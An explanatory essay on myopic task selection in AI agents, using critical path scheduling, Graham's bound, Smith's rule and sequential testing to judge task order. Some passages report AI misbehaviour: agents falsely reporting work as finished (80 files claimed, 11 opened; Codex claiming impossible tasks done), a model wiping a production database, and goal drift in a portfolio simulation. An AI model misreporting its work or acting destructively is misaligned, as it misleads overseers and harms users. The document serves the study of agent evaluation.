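# Myopic task selection in AI agents, and what critical path scheduling teaches about it

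## What it means for an agent to choose its next task badly

An AI system working on a long project must repeatedly decide which task to do next, and it can choose badly even when it does every task well. Suppose a company gives a research system ten hours of computing time to find out whether a new way of training a model beats the old one. Only a direct comparison can settle the question. After seven hours, the system has produced clean plots of some pilot data, a tidy code repository and several pages of documentation, but it hasn't started the comparison. Although nothing it has produced is wrong, the company still doesn't know which method is better, and there may no longer be time to find out.

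This mistake is called *myopic task selection*, and defining it requires a few other terms. An *agent* is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. A *scaffold* is the software and prompts around the model that hold its plan, memory and tools, and that divide the work when several models share it. A *subtask* is a piece of the larger project with its own beginning and end, such as writing the documentation. The *planner* is whatever chooses the next subtask, and the *executor* is whatever carries it out. One model often does both jobs in the same stream of text, which makes it easy to mistake a bad choice of subtask for bad execution. *Prioritization quality* is how good the planner's choices are for a given executor. *Execution quality* is how well the executor does whatever subtask it gets.

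### Easy, important and myopic

*Tractability* is how likely the agent is to finish a subtask if it starts now, and how little effort that would take. It depends on the subtask, the agent and the timing. The comparison might be too hard for a weak model but routine for a strong one, and it becomes more tractable once the training data are in place.

*Importance* is how much the project's final result suffers if the agent delays the subtask or leaves it out. Delay and omission can have very different costs. A company may be unable to use the result without documentation, and yet lose nothing if the agent writes it in the last hour. (Critical path scheduling, which finds the longest chain of dependent subtasks in a project, is a way of working out what a delay costs.)

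Myopic task selection means choosing subtasks because they are tractable when another choice would give a better expected final result. Some made-up numbers for the research agent illustrate the second half of that definition. The plots and documentation take three hours and always succeed. One attempt at the comparison takes four hours and has a 50% chance of working, and after a failure the agent can try again at the same odds. An answer to the company's question is worth 100 points. Finished plots and documentation add 5, with or without an answer.

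If the agent starts with the comparison, half the time it has an answer after four hours and finishes the plots as well, for 105 points. A quarter of the time, the first attempt fails and the second works, which leaves two hours, too few for the plots, and the total is 100. In the remaining quarter, both attempts fail and the agent scores nothing. The expected result is 0.5 × 105 + 0.25 × 100 = 77.5. If the agent starts with the plots instead, it has seven hours left, enough for only one attempt at the comparison, and the expected result is 5 + 0.5 × 100 = 55. Starting with the plots therefore gives the agent a *regret* of 22.5 points, which is the expected final result of the best available choice minus that of the choice it made.

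With one more hour, eleven in total, the agent has time for the plots and two attempts at the comparison, in any order. The expected result is 80 either way, so starting with the plots does not lower it.

The logs of a ten-hour run and an eleven-hour run that both start with the plots would look the same for the first three hours, but that choice is bad in the shorter run and harmless in the longer one. Counting how often an agent picks the easy subtask therefore doesn't measure myopia. Measuring it requires working out what the alternative was worth. A successful run doesn't show that the agent chose well either, since half of the ten-hour runs that start with the plots still end with an answer.

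The definition also depends on the reason for the choice. An agent might start with the plots because the user's message mentioned them last. Its regret would still be 22.5 points, but it wouldn't have chosen the plots for their ease, so making the comparison easier wouldn't change its behaviour. To tell these reasons apart, experiments must vary how easy a subtask is while keeping its importance fixed.

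### Failures that look the same from outside

Users tend to call all of this laziness. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) collects several rather different complaints of this kind. The closest to myopic selection comes from Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, who audited nearly 7,000 sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and concluded that it was defaulting to the easiest or fastest actions instead of the best ones. This is suggestive evidence at best, because Laurenzo also found the tool cutting its reasoning short, and a single action in a coding session is often much smaller than a subtask.

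Some agents simply stop early. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to check and, where possible, fix. Claude Code reported that all 80 were done, though it had opened only 11. Whether those were the best 11 to start with hardly matters here. An agent that stops early leaves work undone that it had the means to do, while a myopic agent may be busy until the last minute of its budget. (The false report is a separate fault, and arguably a worse one.)

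Doing the right subtask carelessly is a different failure from choosing the wrong one. Bruno Lemos, a developer at Unlayer, reported that an OpenAI model wiped a production database while running tests. Running tests is usually a sensible next step, so the model probably chose well but did the work badly. A better planner would probably not have saved the data.

Lack of skill is a harder case because it changes which choice is right. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its coding agent Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks, in one case a change to code that didn't exist. Suppose the agent in the research example had no chance of completing the comparison. Then starting with the plots would be correct, because 5 points is better than none. An agent that avoids a subtask it can't do is not myopic, even if it looks myopic in the log, though it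 should tell someone that it can't do the subtask. So before calling a choice myopic, an evaluator needs to know how often the agent succeeds at the hard subtask when forced to try it.

Finally, an agent can choose badly because it has drifted from its original goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio and told them to minimise its carbon emissions, but to pursue profit first as a step towards that goal. Once the profit phase ended, the agents were supposed to return to cutting emissions, but some did so only partly or not at all. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 rounds of profit-seeking. The models tested date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about today's agents.

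The method is still useful because the researchers asked the agent at the end of each run which goal it was following. Agents with high drift scores often named profit, or a blend of profit and emissions. A myopic agent, by contrast, should be able to name the right goal even if it then goes back to refining its plots.

One of their results is hard to assign to either failure. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, and its new investments always followed the emissions goal at least as closely as in the baseline runs. Yet after the longest profit phase, with simulated emails and news pushing it towards profit, it failed to sell most of its old high-emission stocks. The share of such stocks in its portfolio ended 0.72 above the baseline, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible score. Arike and colleagues count this as goal drift through inaction. But the agent's instructions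 included selling those stocks, and it could state its goal correctly, so the result looks about as much like a neglected subtask as a lost goal. The scores give no evidence that ease had anything to do with the neglect.

### The same habit in people

Emergency doctors choose their next patient many times in a shift, much as an agent chooses its next task. KC, Staats, Kouchaki and Gino (2020), in *Task Selection and Workload*, studied six years of data from a hospital emergency department and found that doctors turned to easier patients when their workload rose. The researchers call this task completion preference. Each additional patient under a doctor's care was associated with an 8% higher chance of picking a less severe case, according to Fast Company.

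An earlier version of the study sets out the design in detail. KC, Staats and colleagues (2017), in a working paper with nearly the same title, used two years of data covering more than 90,000 patient visits. In that department a triage nurse rates how severe each case is, the patient joins an electronic queue, and doctors pick their next patient from it. Because the hospital recorded the time of every arrival, pickup and discharge, the researchers could reconstruct which patients were waiting at the moment of each choice. They then modelled the odds of an easy pick as a function of how many patients the doctor already had, 4.3 on average. The coefficient was 0.166, and since e^0.166 is about 1.18, each extra patient raised the odds of an easy pick by 18%. (This doesn't contradict the 8% figure. The two versions cover different periods, and odds are not the same thing as chances.)

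Choosing easy patients under load was not obviously a bad choice. As the working paper points out, operations courses teach people to do the shortest job first to cut average waiting times. The evidence that something went wrong comes from comparing doctors with each other. After adjustment for difficulty, the half with the stronger preference for easy patients under load took 5.6% longer per patient than the other half. They also generated 0.291 fewer of the billing units that insurers pay for per patient, against an average of 5.15. The 2020 article shows a similar pattern over more years. Throughput per shift looked better at first but was worse after adjustment for the complexity of the cases, and doctors who did easier work showed less learning.

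The evidence that picking easy cases makes doctors slower is weaker than the evidence about which patients they pick. KC and colleagues suggest that these doctors may be slower because they miss practice on harder cases, but slower doctors may instead pick easy cases because they are struggling to keep up. A comparison between doctors in one hospital can't really separate these explanations. KC and colleagues also describe research by Ibañez and others on radiologists, who often jumped to the shortest case in their queue and lost time by doing so. The delay probably came from searching the queue rather than from doing easy work.

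Both versions of the study also include a laboratory experiment, which deserves much less weight. Participants typed a page of text shown sideways on their screen, and half of them also counted words in a song while typing. They then chose an easy or a difficult task to do next. In the working paper, 86% of those who counted words chose the easy task, against 61% of the others. Fast Company reports 76% against 64% for the published study. The 2017 explanation was the good feeling of having finished something, and the data did not support a sense of progress as the cause. By 2020 the explanation was fatigue together with a sense of progress.

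There is also a question about the laboratory data. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators say where the data in their joint papers came from, Bradley Staats wrote that Gino collected and analysed the laboratory data and had no part in the field study. None of the other three authors ever had the raw laboratory data. The site does not vet the answers it posts. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after allegations of research misconduct (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). Gino denies the allegations and was still fighting the case in August 2026 (Ethier, *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard 'Tries To Completely Sidestep' The Central Question*, 2026). This does not show that the experiment is unsound, but the case that people prefer easy tasks should rest on the emergency department data.

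In the hospital, somebody has to infer which choice would have been better. Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018), in *The Mere Urgency Effect*, avoided that problem by making one option plainly worse. Across five experiments, people became more likely to pick a lower-paying task when it came with a short deadline, even though they had ample time to do it. One experiment, which the marketing newsletter Why We Buy describes, offered three Hershey's Kisses for a task that expired in 10 minutes and five for a task that expired in 24 hours. In the control group, which had no false urgency, 13.3% still took the smaller reward. Without that group, the researchers would have attributed these choices to the deadline too.

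Ercolano (2018), in *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines*, reports that the effect was stronger in people who thought of themselves as busy, and that it shrank when the researchers reminded participants of the payoffs as they chose. The researchers also argue that perceived ease doesn't explain why people picked the urgent task. As with the doctors, though, people were swayed by a feature of the task other than its value.

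The behaviour alone can't show that agents pick easy subtasks for the same reasons people do, even though they learned from human writing. Tiredness is a natural explanation for a doctor late in a shift but a strange one for a language model. When Anthropic responded to complaints like Laurenzo's, it put the trouble down to several programming problems. One of them was a change meant to make the model less wordy, a cause that wouldn't apply to doctors. The human studies are more useful for suggesting things to try than for explaining what agents do. For instance, a scaffold could show the agent what each subtask is worth every time it chooses, much as the urgency study reminded people of the payoffs. Whether that would help an agent is an open question, and the answer probably depends on why the agent was choosing badly.

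## Working out which subtask should come first

When subtasks depend on each other, an evaluator can use the *critical path method*, which engineers have used since the late 1950s, to work out much of what a different choice would have been worth. The method takes a list of subtasks, with their durations and dependencies, and calculates the shortest possible duration of the project and how long each subtask can be delayed without making the project longer.

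The method began at the chemical company DuPont, which wanted a better way to schedule construction. *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989) dates the start to December 1956, when DuPont gave the problem to Morgan Walker, one of its engineers. Walker asked the computer maker Remington Rand Univac for help, and James Kelley, who worked there, turned the problem into mathematics. By the end of July 1957 they could schedule a small plant of 61 jobs on a Univac I computer.

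Their first full test was a $10 million chemical plant. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, report that only about 10% of its jobs were critical, meaning that any delay to them would delay the whole plant. DuPont's ordinary schedulers had drawn up their own list of critical deliveries. The computer found seven among 156, including three missing from that list. People who know a project well can evidently be wrong about what is holding it up, so an evaluator should calculate which subtasks are critical instead of relying on an impression.

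The US Navy, which was developing the Polaris missile, started a project called PERT (Program Evaluation Research Task) in January 1958. The Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) sets out much the same calculation, except that engineers give three estimates of each duration instead of one, because research is hard to predict. Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues (1959) brought the method to a wider audience in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*. The name "critical path" comes from PERT; Kelley and Walker had called it the "main chain".

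### The calculation on a seven-task project

Suppose an agent has to build a data pipeline (A), write the training code (B), run the experiments (C) and write up the results (G), in that order. It also has three tidying jobs (D, E and F), which it can do at any time before the write-up.

The *forward pass* finds the earliest time at which each subtask can start and finish. A subtask with no predecessors can start at hour 0, and any other can start when the last of its predecessors finishes. The pipeline takes 3 hours, the training code 4 and the experiments 5, so the experiments finish at hour 12. The tidying jobs could all be finished by hour 2, but the write-up still has to wait for the experiments. The write-up takes 2 hours, so the project ends at hour 14.

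The *backward pass* works back from hour 14 to find the latest each subtask can start and finish without delaying the project. Each subtask must finish by the earliest of its successors' latest starts. The write-up must start by hour 12, so the experiments and the tidying jobs must all finish by then. The experiments must therefore start by hour 7, but a tidying job takes only 2 hours and can start as late as hour 10. A subtask's *slack* is its latest start minus its earliest start.

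| Subtask | Hours | Must follow | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest start | Latest finish | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: data pipeline | 3 | – | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B: training code | 4 | A | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| C: experiments | 5 | B | 7 | 12 | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| D, E, F: tidying, each | 2 | – | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| G: write-up | 2 | C, D, E, F | 12 | 14 | 12 | 14 | 0 |

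The chain A-B-C-G has no slack. It is the *critical path*, the longest chain of dependent subtasks, and its 14 hours are the shortest possible *makespan*, the time from the start of the project to the end of its last subtask. Each tidying job has 10 hours of slack, but the write-up still can't start until it is finished. Subtasks in the same chain share their slack, so the figures shouldn't be added together. If E had to follow D, each would have 8 hours of slack, but any delay to D would reduce E's slack by the same amount.

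Now suppose two agents share the work, and whenever one is free it takes the ready subtask with the least slack. One agent works down the critical path while the other finishes the tidying by hour 6, and the project takes 14 hours. If they take the shortest ready subtask instead, both begin by tidying. At hour 2, one moves on to the last tidying job and the other starts the pipeline. The pipeline has no slack, so this 2-hour delay extends the whole project to 16 hours.

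### When there is only one worker

These slack figures assume that the project has as many workers as it can use. Kelley and Walker acknowledged this, writing that considerations of manpower and equipment "are conspicuous by their absence". In one case, their schedule required 27 mechanics when DuPont had only 8, and fitting the work to 8 people lengthened the critical path by about 20%.

With a single worker, the critical path no longer determines the makespan. The seven subtasks add up to 20 hours, so a lone agent that never waits will finish at hour 20 in any of the 120 permitted orders. *Makespan Minimization with OR-Precedence Constraints* (2019) notes that a lone worker who takes whatever is ready finishes as early as possible even if some subtasks only become available later.

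So when the order matters for a lone agent, the reason is something this calculation leaves out, most obviously a deadline. Suppose the agent must stop at hour 14. If it puts the critical path first, it finishes the experiments by hour 12. If it does the shortest subtasks first, it spends 6 hours tidying, finishes the training code at hour 13 and is only an hour into the experiments when time runs out. By then it has finished five subtasks, while the critical-first agent has finished four. Counting finished subtasks would therefore rank the shortest-first agent higher, even if the user needs the experiments.

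However, the critical path doesn't have to come first. The agent can do any one tidying job before the experiments and still finish them by hour 14, but it can't do two. Of the 120 permitted orders, 24 meet this limit, and only 6 of those leave all the tidying until last. An evaluator who marked down every agent that did some tidying early would be wrong about the other 18.

Neither agent reaches the write-up, which has to follow all three tidying jobs, so the user gets nothing to read. The evaluator should check whether that dependency is real, because people drawing up a plan can easily record a preference as a dependency. If the tidying only makes the repository look neater, the critical-first agent could write up its results without it and deliver them at exactly hour 14, but the shortest-first agent still couldn't.

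Order also matters when the agent has to wait for a job that it started itself. Suppose the experiments need an hour of the agent's attention and then run for 4 hours on a cluster. An agent that puts the critical path first has them running by hour 8, does two tidying jobs while they run, and completes the project at hour 16. An agent that tidies first has nothing left to do while the experiments run, so it sits idle for 4 hours and finishes at hour 20. The agent should start cluster jobs early because they run while it does other work. A wait for something outside the agent's control, such as a dataset that arrives at hour 5, doesn't have this effect, because no choice of order can make it end sooner.

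Failures are another reason to care about order. If the experiments show that the data pipeline has been corrupting its output, an agent that puts the critical path first knows this by hour 12, while one that tidies first may not find out until hour 18. Fixing the pipeline may also undo some of the tidying. If two of the three jobs need doing again, the agent that tidied first loses another 4 hours, which the other agent had not yet spent. (How much an early warning is worth depends on probabilities and payoffs, which the critical path method doesn't use.)

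A lone agent loses nothing by tidying first if the user only needs the finished project and there is no deadline, nothing to run in the background, and no real chance of failure or rework. The evaluator might find the order odd but shouldn't score it as a mistake.

### How much a bad order can cost a team

With several workers, order can change the makespan, but only by a limited factor. Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, considered *m* identical workers, each of whom takes the next ready subtask from a priority list and finishes it without interruption. Durations are fixed, and nobody is idle while a subtask is ready. Under those conditions, any order takes at most 2 − 1/*m* times as long as the best possible schedule. For one worker the factor is 1, so order doesn't affect the makespan. For two workers it is 1.5, and for ten it is 1.9.

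Chekuri and Kim (2009) give a short proof in their lecture notes *CS 598CSC*. Let *W* be the total hours of work and *L* the length of the longest chain. No schedule can take less than *W*/*m*, because the *m* workers have to do all the work, and none can take less than *L*, because the subtasks in a chain can't overlap.

In any schedule that follows Graham's rules, some subtask finishes last. The last time a worker was idle before this subtask started, the subtask can't have been ready, or that worker would have taken it. One of its predecessors must therefore still have been running. Repeating the argument from that predecessor back to the start of the schedule traces out a chain of subtasks. A subtask from this chain is running whenever any worker is idle, so the periods with an idle worker can't add up to more than *L*.

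Call the total length of those periods *P*. At least one worker is busy throughout them, which leaves at most *W* − *P* hours of work for the times when everyone is busy, and *m* workers get through that in (*W* − *P*)/*m* hours. This gives

makespan ≤ *P* + (*W* − *P*)/*m* ≤ *W*/*m* + (1 − 1/*m*) × *L*.

Neither *W*/*m* nor *L* exceeds the best makespan, so the right-hand side is at most 2 − 1/*m* times that makespan.

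The formula in the middle of the proof is often more useful than the final factor. For the seven-task project with two agents, the factor of 1.5 guarantees that no order takes more than 21 hours, while the formula lowers that limit to 20/2 + 14/2 = 17 hours. The shortest-first order takes 16 hours, and checking the cases shows that no other order takes longer as long as neither agent idles needlessly.

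Taking short subtasks first can be as bad as the bound allows. In one of Graham's examples, two workers have two one-hour subtasks and one two-hour subtask, with no dependencies. If one worker starts the long subtask immediately while the other does the two short ones, they finish in 2 hours. If they do the short ones first, one worker then does the long one while the other is idle, and they finish in 3 hours.

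Putting the longest chain first isn't always best either. Graham found that always taking the ready subtask at the head of the longest remaining chain can, in the worst case, take 2 − 2/(*m* + 1) times the best makespan, where *m* is the number of workers. That is 1.33 for two workers and 1.82 for ten, not much better than the guarantee for any order. Typical cases are milder, and ratios of around 1.1 were common in the simulations Graham cites. An evaluator should therefore compare a team's makespan with the best achievable one rather than check whether the team followed the critical path.

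Finding that best makespan can be hard for large projects. Das and Wiese (2025), in *A simpler QPTAS for scheduling jobs with precedence constraints*, describe a result by Svensson for subtasks that all take the same time. If a variant of the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproven assumption about which problems are hard for computers, is true, then no efficient method can guarantee a makespan within a factor smaller than 2 of the best for every number of workers. *Precedence Constraint Scheduling on a Fixed Number of Machines* (2026) gives an exact method for equal-length subtasks when the number of workers is fixed. OpenAI had solved the case of three workers in September 2026. But the running time for three workers grows roughly as the 94th power of the number of subtasks, which makes the method impractical for planning projects. With a dozen subtasks or fewer, a computer can usually try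 every order.

Graham's bound also helps diagnose delays. If ten agents take five times as long as they should, the order of their work can't be the main reason, as long as the bound's assumptions roughly hold. The evaluator should look instead for idle agents, repeated work, or subtasks that the project never needed. But the bound limits only the makespan, not how much an agent loses by having the wrong subtasks finished at a deadline. For a lone agent the factor is exactly 1, yet in the 14-hour example a bad order kept it from finishing the experiments.

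Graham's paper also shows that adding a worker can make a project take longer if the priority list stays the same. Suppose the list has one subtask of 3 hours, then three of 2 hours, four of 4 hours and one of 9 hours, and the 4-hour subtasks can't start until the last of the 2-hour ones is done. Three workers finish in 12 hours. With four workers, the 4-hour subtasks are ready sooner, and because they are higher on the list than the 9-hour subtask, they occupy everyone until hour 6. The 9-hour subtask then starts at hour 6 instead of hour 2, and the project takes 15 hours. Graham proved that a change from *n* to *n*′ workers can multiply the makespan by at most 1 + (*n* − 1)/*n*′, which is 1.5 here. If a team slows down after gaining an agent, reordering its list may therefore be enough to fix the problem.

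### Durations and subtasks that nobody knows in advance

An agent rarely knows how long a subtask will take. In PERT, the planner makes an optimistic, a likely and a pessimistic estimate, and uses (optimistic + 4 × likely + pessimistic)/6 as the average. Suppose the experiments will probably take 5 hours, but could take 3 if everything works or 13 if it doesn't. The average is then (3 + 20 + 13)/6 = 6 hours, which moves the expected end of the project from hour 14 to hour 15. PERT estimates the standard deviation as a sixth of the range, here about 1.7 hours. If the finishing time is roughly normally distributed, as PERT assumes, the chance of finishing within 14 hours is only about 27%, even though the likely estimates add up to 14 hours.

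Even this tends to be too optimistic when several chains run in parallel. Suppose two subtasks each independently take either 2 or 6 hours, with equal probability, and the next subtask needs both. Each takes 4 hours on average, but the next subtask can start at hour 2 only if both are quick, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it starts at hour 6, so its average start is hour 5. *On the Expected Duration of PERT Type Networks* develops two better estimates of a project's expected duration, but both are still too optimistic. The error grows when parallel chains have similar averages and widely varying durations. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real project of this kind, where a manager using PERT would have thought the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor.

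Bad estimates often affect the finishing date more than they affect the right order. In the seven-task project, a tidying job could delay the write-up only if it took more than 12 hours instead of 2. Rough guesses are enough to show that, with two agents, one should start on the pipeline. When two chains are nearly the same length, a small error can change which is critical, and the evaluator shouldn't fault an agent for picking either.

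Graham's bound holds for every order of subtasks, even one that an agent picked without knowing the durations. But it assumes that the order doesn't change the durations or the list of subtasks, and agents' projects fit that assumption badly. For example, tidying the code first might make the experiments quicker to debug, but tidying it too early might create rework that another order would have avoided.

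Agents also discover subtasks as they go. Only after fixing one failing test do they learn whether it was hiding ten more. In a single project, this mostly makes the slack figures unreliable. It can do much more harm when new projects keep arriving, as Agrawal, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling is Hard Even for Trees*. In their model, the scheduler learns that a subtask exists only once all its predecessors are done, and it tries to minimize the longest time that any project takes from arrival to completion. They prove that in the worst case every such scheduler does worse than the best possible schedule by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of workers, as long as the best possible time is at least as large as that number.

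The hard cases in their proof consist of layers of subtasks that all look alike. In each layer, one subtask unlocks the next layer and any others unlock nothing. A scheduler that can't tell them apart may do the one that matters last, leaving too little ready work later to keep everyone busy. A scheduler that sees the dependencies when a project arrives can avoid most of this loss, at least when the dependencies form a tree. Real projects are probably easier to schedule than these worst cases, because their subtasks don't all look alike. An agent can usually guess that repairing a broken build will unlock more work than renaming variables. Agrawal and colleagues leave open how much partial information, such as advice about the critical path, a scheduler needs to do well.

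An evaluator therefore has to judge each choice by what the agent could have known at the time, recalculating slack at every decision from only the subtasks and estimates available then. This needn't take much work. When changes to the chemical plant altered about 40% of Kelley and Walker's plan in 1958, updating it took only about 10% of the effort of drawing it up.

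## When the easy task should come first, and when the risky one should

Slack only concerns when the project ends, which isn't always what users care about most. They may benefit from each piece as soon as it is ready, or they may mainly want to know whether the project can work at all. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020) explains that one schedule is better than another only with respect to a stated criterion. An evaluator who doesn't state one will call some sound choices myopic.

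### When each finished piece has its own value

Suppose an agent has three unrelated bugs to fix. A display glitch takes 1 hour, a login error 2 hours and a crash 5 hours. Users lose 1 point for every hour the glitch stays open, 6 for the login error and 10 for the crash.

Smith (1956), in *Various optimizers for single-stage production*, gave the rule for this kind of problem. If a job's *weight* is the penalty for each hour spent waiting for it, the total penalty is lowest when the worker does the jobs in increasing order of duration divided by weight. The ratios are 0.33 for the login error, 0.5 for the crash and 1 for the glitch, so the agent should fix them in that order. The total penalty is then 2 × 6 + 7 × 10 + 8 × 1 = 90 points, compared with 99 for shortest-first and 100 for longest-first.

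The proof works by swapping two neighbouring jobs. Suppose the worker does jobs *a* and *b* one straight after the other, and that they have durations *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ and weights *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ. Swapping them doesn't affect any other job, because together they fill the same stretch of time in either order. If *a* goes first, *b* waits an extra *p*ₐ hours, which adds *w*ᵦ*p*ₐ to the total weighted delay. If *b* goes first, *a* waits an extra *p*ᵦ hours, which adds *w*ₐ*p*ᵦ. So *a* should go first when *w*ᵦ*p*ₐ is less than *w*ₐ*p*ᵦ, or equivalently when *p*ₐ/*w*ₐ is less than *p*ᵦ/*w*ᵦ. Any schedule that breaks Smith's rule has at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair reduces the total.

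With equal weights, the rule becomes shortest-first. An agent that works through a queue of equally important tickets by picking the easiest one each time is therefore minimizing the average wait, and an evaluator has no reason to mark it down. With other criteria, the same three bugs need other orders:

| What the user wants | Best order |
|---|---|
| Shortest average wait for a fix | Glitch, login error, crash |
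| Lowest total cost of open bugs | Login error, crash, glitch |
| Crash fixed by hour 5, login error by hour 7, glitch by hour 8 | Crash, login error, glitch |
| All three fixed as early as possible | Any order |

The third row orders the tasks by due date, which keeps the worst delay as small as possible. The online guide *single machine scheduling* credits this rule to Jackson (1955).

Smith's rule needs known durations, a single worker, and jobs that don't depend on each other. *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* extends it to some cases where costs are discounted over time. The rule also needs each job to be worth something by itself, which is often false in research. If the company only wants to know which training method is better, tidy plots have almost no weight until the comparison exists, even if the agent could make them quickly.

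### When one failure ends the project

Smith's rule also assumes that every job succeeds. Suppose instead that a project has two parts that must both work. The risky part takes 6 hours and fails with probability 0.6, while the safe part takes 4 hours and fails with probability 0.02. The failures are independent, and the agent stops as soon as either part fails.

If the agent does the risky part first, it always spends 6 hours on it and goes on to the 4-hour safe part 40% of the time, for an average of 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 hours. If it does the safe part first, it goes on to the risky part 98% of the time, and the average rises to 4 + 0.98 × 6 = 9.88 hours.

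The general rule is to do the parts in increasing order of cost divided by probability of failure. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) traces the rule to Mitten in 1960, and to Boothroyd and Kadane, who found it independently. The proof again compares the two orders of a pair of parts. If the parts cost *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ and fail with probabilities *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ, doing *a* first saves the cost of *b* whenever *a* fails, an average saving of *q*ₐ*c*ᵦ. Doing *b* first saves *q*ᵦ*c*ₐ on average. So *a* should go first when *c*ₐ/*q*ₐ is less than *c*ᵦ/*q*ᵦ. The ratio is 6/0.6 = 10 for the risky part and 4/0.02 = 200 for the safe one, so the risky part should go first.

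Such models need precise probabilities, which *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) describes as a significant drawback. Precision hardly matters in this example, because the risky part should go first as long as its chance of failure is above 3%. An estimate of 60% could be badly wrong without changing the order.

The rule doesn't always put the riskiest part first, because it also considers how long each part takes. Suppose the project also needs licensed data, and the agent can check in ten minutes whether the licence allows this use. If there is a 5% chance that it doesn't, the ratio is about 3.3, and the check should come before the 6-hour part. An agent that begins with a few quick checks like this has the order right, even if it looks as if it is avoiding the hard work.

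In the 39% of projects where both parts work, either order takes 10 hours, so an evaluator who looks only at successful runs will find no difference between them. The evaluator will also miss the advantage of risky-first if the test makes the agent keep working until its budget runs out, because that advantage comes from stopping early. The test has to let the agent stop, and the evaluator has to count the hours this saves.

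If the two parts are alternative ways to get the same result and one success is enough, the agent should instead try them in increasing order of time divided by probability of *success*, as Ünlüyurt (2025) explains in *Sequential testing problem*. With the same numbers, starting with the safe route takes 4.12 hours on average, against 8.4 for starting with the risky one. If any two of three parts would be enough, the agent should start with one that is among the first two in both this order and the order based on probability of failure. An evaluator should therefore check whether the hard option was still necessary if the easy one worked before objecting to an agent trying the easy one first.

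These rules also become less reliable when failures are linked, for instance because both parts rely on the same flawed dataset. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is then NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. De Reyck and Leus (2008), in *R&D project scheduling when activities may fail*, prove a similar hardness result for the case where a single failure ends the project and the planner maximizes expected present value.

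Adding agents shortens the wait for a result but increases the total hours worked. Two agents could start both parts of the example at once and learn the outcome after 5.96 hours on average, compared with 7.6 hours for one agent that does the risky part first. But they would use 9.96 agent-hours instead of 7.6. In the model that Agnetis and colleagues study, where every test takes the same time, a deadline is the only reason to run tests side by side.

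Picking the lowest ratio each time can also be a mistake when there is a deadline. In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, two workers have two hours for three one-hour checks. One check is free and fails 10% of the time, another costs 1 and fails 90% of the time, and the last costs 10 and fails 10% of the time. The free check has the lowest ratio. If the team runs it alone and it passes, the other two have to run together in the second hour, so the average cost is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. If the team runs the risky check alongside the free one, the last check is needed only when both pass, and the average cost falls to 1 + 0.09 × 10 = 1.9.

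### The monkey and the pedestal

The best-known version of risky-first comes from Astro Teller, who runs X, the laboratory for ambitious inventions at Google's parent company. In *Tackle the Monkey First* (Teller, 2016), a team has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. Teller advises spending no time on the pedestal, because anyone can build one and it is useless if the monkey can't learn. Under the testing rule, the pedestal has a very large ratio because it almost never fails.

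Teller thinks people build the pedestal first because the boss will ask for a status update, and a nice pedestal is easier to show than a list of failed training methods. (An agent whose user judges it by visible progress might have a similar incentive, though the story is no evidence that agents respond to it.)

Teller's real example is Foghorn, a project to turn seawater into fuel. Making the fuel was relatively straightforward, and the main doubt was whether it could compete on price. The team concentrated on that question and eventually ended the project. The monkey here was a question about costs, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that the riskiest subtask is the most technically difficult one.

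### Good reasons for an easy start

An easy subtask can be worth doing early for what the agent learns from it. Suppose a one-hour prototype would expose two-thirds of the failures in the risky part, ending the project 40% of the time. In the other 60% of cases, the risky part fails only a third of the time, so the average total is 1 + 0.6 × (6 + 2/3 × 4) = 6.2 hours, compared with 7.6 without the prototype. Reading the code or running its existing tests can help in the same way. *Introducing The Moonshot Podcast* (Teller, 2025) also describes X's quick, crude prototypes, such as pressure chambers made from restaurant chicken fryers, as cycles of learning.

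But a quick look isn't always informative. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents sets of six problems with one shared budget. In one experiment, the agents had to take one action on every problem before taking a second action on any. In coding, this helped all three models tested. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, went from solving 2.60 problems per set to 4.10. In mathematics, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose only slightly, from 4.48 to 4.56, and GLM-5.2 fell from 4.48 to 4.04. Wang and colleagues suggest that compiling and testing code shows where more effort would help, whereas a brief attempt at a maths problem often doesn't.

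Other workers may also be waiting. If an agent can settle a data format in half an hour and three other agents can't start without it, each hour of delay wastes three agent-hours. Under Smith's rule, the format then has a weight of 3 and a ratio of about 0.17, which puts it ahead of most of the agent's other possible tasks. In the seven-task project, by contrast, only the write-up was waiting for the tidying.

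Finally, an early usable result protects the user if the run might end unexpectedly. Suppose the full version of a tool takes 8 hours and is worth 100 points, while a basic version takes 2 hours and is worth 40. Building the basic version first delays the full one to hour 9. If there is a 30% chance that the run ends between hours 2 and 8, and a further 5% chance that it ends in the next hour, going straight for the full version is worth 0.70 × 100 = 70 points on average, while starting with the basic version is worth 0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 40 = 79. The extra hour would be wasted if there were no risk of interruption and no benefit from having the basic version early.

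### Staying too long with a hard subtask

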